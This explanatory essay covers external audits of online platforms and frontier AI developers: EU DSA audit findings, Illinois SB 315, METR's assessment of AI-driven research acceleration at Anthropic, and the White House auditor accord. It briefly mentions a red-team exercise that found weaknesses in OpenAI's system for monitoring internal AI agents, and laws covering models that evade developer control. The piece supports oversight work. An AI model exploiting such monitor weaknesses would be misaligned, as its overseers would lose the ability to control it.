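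Albert asks whether a platform can now replace an inconvenient auditor with a more deferential one. The sequence looks bad for X but does not prove its motive. The Act does not require a company to keep the same auditor, and some other EU audit rules make companies change auditors periodically to protect independence. Of the 19 services in both rounds, AliExpress was the only other one to switch, and it seems to have moved in the opposite direction, since Zornetta cites a December 2025 audit of AliExpress by FTI, the firm that X had dropped.

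Whatever X's reasons, the rules let it replace a negative finding with no finding. A proceeding and its appeals can last for years, and under the industry's guidance, each yearly audit during that time could also omit a finding. The Commission could prevent this by stating that an investigation does not excuse an auditor from reaching a conclusion. It could also require a new auditor to report whether the platform has fixed each problem its predecessor identified.

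### What the audits revealed and changed

The audits did find mistakes in information platforms had already published. The Act requires regular reports on content moderation, and only 12 of the 19 services fully met the basic reporting duty in the first round. When Deloitte applied Zalando's own method to the company's internal data, its figures differed from those in the public report. Booking.com had published inaccurate numbers of official orders about illegal or unsafe products. X had left out the error rates of its automated moderation. LinkedIn had no inventory of the systems that produced its figures, so Deloitte could not verify those figures. Outsiders without the auditor's access to company records could not have found most of these faults.

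This kind of work suits accountants. Zalando had a number, a method for calculating it and the underlying records, so Deloitte could repeat the calculation. No comparable method exists for deciding whether a platform has done enough to reduce risks to elections or children's health. In those areas, the auditors mostly checked that the platform had a documented process. Their recommendations were usually for clearer policies, better records or staff training.

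Some platforms agreed to change their products or procedures. YouTube agreed to let people label paid promotion when they upload a video from its mobile app. Facebook promised a central list of every place where paid posts can appear, so that staff could check the labels, and TikTok promised to strengthen the controls on its labelling software. X refused to add a label, pointing out that FTI had passed it anyway. A "positive with comments" can prompt a useful fix, but a platform that doesn't want to make the fix can treat it as a pass.

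The reports also revealed the platforms' private benchmarks. The public learned that Facebook allowed seven infringements in a year, so critics can now argue for a stricter limit.

### The 2026 reports and the first audit of ChatGPT

*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reviewed the documents published by 1 December 2026, when the third round was still incomplete. In that round, most platforms compared their protection of children with guidelines that the Commission had issued in July 2025. In the first round, auditors had to rely much more on the platforms' own definitions.

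The same round shows that auditors can reject a platform's argument about what the law requires. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI rejected this argument and rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub had kept its policy after the first rating, which also shows the limit of the auditor's power.

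By then the Commission had fined AliExpress €550 million in connection with the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit goods. In the first round of audits, KPMG had found no outright failures at AliExpress but had withheld judgement on 19 duties because of the Commission's investigation. Those withheld judgements were a warning that a reader looking only for failures would have overlooked.

Auditors will soon have to apply these rules to a chatbot, because ChatGPT has counted as a very large search engine since August 2026, as Peers records. Under the Delegated Regulation, a service's first audit period starts four months after the company is notified, and the auditor must finish within a year of the period's start. ChatGPT's first period begins in December 2026 and the report is due by about December 2027, but the public may not see it until early 2028.

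OpenAI will probably replace the model behind ChatGPT several times in that period. An auditor who tests only the version available in late 2027 could not give reasonable assurance about the whole year. The European Commission's rules entitle the auditor to records of earlier versions and their settings, and the auditor should ask for them in the first week, while OpenAI is still running the earliest version.

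## Auditing frontier AI developers

The EU audit of ChatGPT will examine a service that the public uses. A frontier AI developer also has models it has not released to customers, and its staff may already be using them to build the next ones. An audit of the whole company has to cover these models, along with the company's claims about risk and its internal controls.

A true claim can fail an audit if the evidence offered for it is inadequate. Anthropic publishes reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report on automated AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey about how people used its model. METR objected to the survey's sample size and framing, among other things, and thought the results provided little evidence about the overall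 level of risk.

Auditors can test internal controls by attacking them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) mentions a three-week exercise inside OpenAI in which METR and Redwood Research looked for weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. They found vulnerabilities in the version in use up to 21 July 2026. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this.

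### What Illinois will require

Illinois was the first US state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 in May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The governor signed it in July.

The audit duty applies to a company that has trained a general-purpose model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, counting any later fine-tuning, and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A start-up with an equally powerful model but little revenue does not need an audit.

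From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, the company must hire an outside auditor every year to check that it complies with Section 10 of the Act. From the same date, Section 10 requires the company to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", its written procedures for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft, or evades the control of its developer or user.

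The framework must explain how the company sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Section 10 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so auditors may have to examine the evidence behind a company's public claims. The audit need not cover the duties to report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, which are in other sections.

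Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The Act does not define "financial interest" or specify whether the auditor may also sell consulting to the company. Unlike the EU rules for platforms, it does not limit how many years a company may keep the same auditor. Auditors must have "demonstrated competence", including experience working with experts in the safety of frontier models.

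SB 315 requires the company to give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. The EU rules also mention staff, premises and test environments, but SB 315 mentions only materials. A company could therefore argue that it need not arrange interviews or let the auditor test a model, so the auditor should settle both points in the contract. The company may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and keep them confidential, and may restrict note-taking and copying.

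In the report, the auditor must state whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, assess the internal controls in detail and explain the methods used. The Act sets no deadline for the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The company decides what to redact, and may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

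Only the company and the auditor have a clear right to see the full report. The law firm DLA Piper's analysis, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), points out that no provision explicitly gives a state body access to an unredacted copy. The Illinois General Assembly exempted any unredacted report held by officials from freedom-of-information requests, so it evidently thought they might obtain one. The company must keep the full version while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward, so the attorney general could presumably demand it in a lawsuit.

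A company that skips the audit, makes a prohibited statement or breaks its own framework risks a civil penalty, which can reach $1 million the first time and $3 million each time after that. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. Even for a company with annual revenue of $500 million, a $1 million penalty is only 0.2% of that revenue. An unfavourable audit does not itself lead to a penalty, but it can give the attorney general evidence of a violation, unless the company has redacted the relevant passage.

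### How California and New York differ

California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish similar frameworks, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from January 2027. All three laws use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. The table combines the comparisons in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and DLA Piper's analysis.

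| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Outside audit | Every year | Not required | Not required |
| Time limit for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Registration with the state | Every year | Not required | Every two years |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | Yes | No |
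| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

California and New York require a developer to describe how it uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. Latham & Watkins calls this a "self-described policy commitment". A developer that used outsiders very little could presumably comply by saying so.

### Compliance and safety

Finding that a company has complied with its own framework does not show that its models are safe. SB 315 lists the topics a framework must cover but sets no maximum level of risk. Suppose one developer's framework forbids the release of any model that gives useful help with a biological weapon, while another's requires only that managers discuss the problem before release. If both developers find that their models give such help, discuss it and release them anyway, only the first has broken its framework,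 even though both models put the public in equal danger.

A company can also cross one of its own thresholds while the risk is still low. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets it when the company observes or expects its models to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the increase to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

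A compliance audit is still useful, because a company that ignores its own thresholds is unlikely to notice when the danger becomes serious. The ban on misleading statements could also extend the Illinois audit beyond checking procedures. But the ban exempts good-faith statements that are reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest mistake about a model's safety may not violate it.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

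METR could judge the threshold because Anthropic had let it examine internal data. Bot Mutiny reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed benchmark scores, the computing power used for training, staff numbers and records of how employees used AI. As of January, Brundage and colleagues knew of only one staff interview in any outside assessment of frontier AI.

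Some of this information concerned models that Anthropic had not released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR learned when models became available to most employees, so it could date the company's progress without relying on public launches. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more than it had expected. METR did not request or receive access to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's measurements of them.

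METR had much less access when it evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before the model's release. It had ten business days of API access, scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee (METR, 2026). Anthropic could edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final text. In the longer assessment, METR alone controlled the methods and conclusions.

In the longer assessment, METR examined how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

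| Basis of the estimate | Rate of improvement compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval covers only uncertainty in the models' scores. Assumptions about task difficulty matter at least as much, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR's team was not unanimous about the overall figure. The figure applies to tasks with clear instructions and gradable answers, and progress on more open-ended work may be slower.

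METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it by October, but stressed that this was very uncertain. In informal polls, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR was right to give these polls little weight, because an experiment that takes minutes to program may still have to wait for a long training run.

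Even a precise estimate of 2 would not settle whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold, because the company's policy uses a different baseline. METR warned that progress at Anthropic may have been unusually slow before late 2025. If the rate then was 80% of the fastest earlier rate, doubling it would give 1.6 times the fastest rate. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

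### What the public could not see

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which, according to Brinsa, gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. METR suggested that the public report would have been more informative if it had said "roughly 2".

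The public sentence was consistent with a figure of 1.97, so an auditor who checked only whether it was literally true would have passed it. An auditor applying SB 315 would have to decide whether such a sentence was materially misleading, and would need the private figures to do so.

Readers of METR's own report also lack much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose the removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material. According to Bot Mutiny, the material METR saw but could not describe included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

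Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to develop AI faster. METR reported this reasoning without endorsing it.

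The redactions matter most for predictions. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders cannot judge how well the evidence supports this finding because Anthropic redacted the details. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts AI systems that fully drive their own improvement less than a year away.

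Anthropic also narrowed the assessment while it was under way. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped this check before METR reached a conclusion. The Illinois Act would give an auditor a stronger position in such a dispute, but only if the information was reasonably necessary for judging compliance with Section 10.

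### The White House accord

The Illinois audits do not start until 2028, but six companies have promised the White House they will hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

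The accord had no deadlines until the companies met government officials on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company would "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". By the same date, the companies will announce how they plan to introduce technical safety controls. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

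The auditors have no set date to finish, so a company can meet the year-end deadline by signing a contract. Its auditor may also start work before the company has written the standards for its controls. The phrase "monitor model safety" could cover more than compliance with a framework, but it is too vague to be an audit criterion.

### Federal proposals and the companies' positions

Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the voluntary accord legally binding. In June 2026, President Trump had also signed an executive order that set up a government review process for new frontier models, which is voluntary too.

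Two members of Congress, one from each party, released a draft of the "Great American AI Act". It would require large frontier developers to hire "independent verification organisations" to audit them, and the federal government would license and oversee the auditors. In July, DLA Piper described the text as a discussion draft, which legislators circulate for comment before introducing a bill. Licensing could exclude incompetent auditors, but developers would still hire their own. A Virginia law requires state officials to study whether a similar scheme would work.

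A federal audit law could also replace the Illinois audit in practice. SB 315 lets a developer comply by following federal rules that the state has designated as equivalent, and those rules must include independent audits at least as demanding as the Illinois audit. The accord does not meet this condition while it remains voluntary.

All six companies accepted outside auditors in principle by signing the accord, but this does not commit them to supporting a legal requirement for audits or to letting auditors publish their findings. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spoke at the White House about the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended.

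In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish information that is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. It therefore plans to give outsiders deep access and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. It has started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. This is a reasonable compromise if readers trust the evaluators, but they also have to trust Anthropic's redactions.

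### Are there enough qualified auditors?

Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify as auditors under SB 315 at first. Financial auditors may not understand AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence that the Act requires. Latham & Watkins suggests that cybersecurity auditors and others in related fields could acquire the expertise by 2028. The companies that signed the accord had only four weeks from the December meeting to find an auditor.

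METR's assessment of one question took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks. An Illinois framework covers ten topics. As a rough estimate, if each took as much work, auditing one company would take about 5.4 person-years, and auditing six would take about 32. Brundage and colleagues' estimate of a few hundred full-time specialists suggests that the total number of experts may not be the main obstacle. It may be harder to find people who understand both auditing and AI, have no ties to the company and are free to do the work.

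A small pool of auditors also means that the same organisation examines many companies. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments. This helps it compare companies, but if its methods miss a problem at one, they may miss it at all five. Repeat audits by a second team, which Brundage and colleagues propose, could catch some of these problems.

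### Conflicts of interest

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. Such conflicts will be common while evaluators and developers recruit from the same small group of experts, so disclosure and a second reviewer are sensible precautions.

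An unpaid evaluator may still depend on a company for access. METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR publicly criticised the February risk report in May, and Anthropic still gave it access in August, so the criticism does not seem to have had that effect. This is encouraging, but it involves only one company and one evaluator.

A legal right to information would protect auditors better than a company's goodwill. But under SB 315, that right belongs to whichever auditor the company hires, and the company can choose a different one the next year, as X did after a critical platform audit. Here too, the law could require the new auditor to follow up on the previous auditor's findings.

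### Security

Each outsider who sees a developer's secrets could leak them or become a target for thieves. The security measures in SB 315 reduce this risk, but an auditor who cannot take notes or keep copies may be unable to defend a disputed finding. The developer could store the auditor's working papers on its own premises, in a sealed archive that neither side can alter alone.

How much to publish is harder to settle. If the evidence that Anthropic redacted would help other developers move faster, publishing it could increase the acceleration that METR was measuring. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered. A government official who could read the full report could check the redactions without publishing anything. SB 315 would do more to resolve such disputes if it clearly gave the attorney general the right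 to read full reports.

### Speed

METR published its review of the August risk report 113 days after the date of the models it covered. If Anthropic's models were improving at twice the earlier rate, they progressed as much in that time as they previously would have in about seven and a half months. Brinsa argues that such delays matter more when each model helps to build the next, because oversight has to happen between an internal advance and its disclosure. With yearly audits, the latest public report could describe the company as it was more than a year earlier.

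Auditors who stay inside a company, as METR's team at Anthropic may do, can notice changes sooner. Internal controls may change more slowly than models, so a finding about who can stop a release might remain useful after the model changes. Illinois will require developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of risks from internal use, normally every three months. Developers write these summaries themselves, but an auditor can later check them against the underlying records.

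SB 315 does not require developers to wait for the auditor before any release, so the direct delay to their products, which they may worry about, should be small. But a company could use a dangerous model internally, or sell it, for months before an auditor examined that decision.
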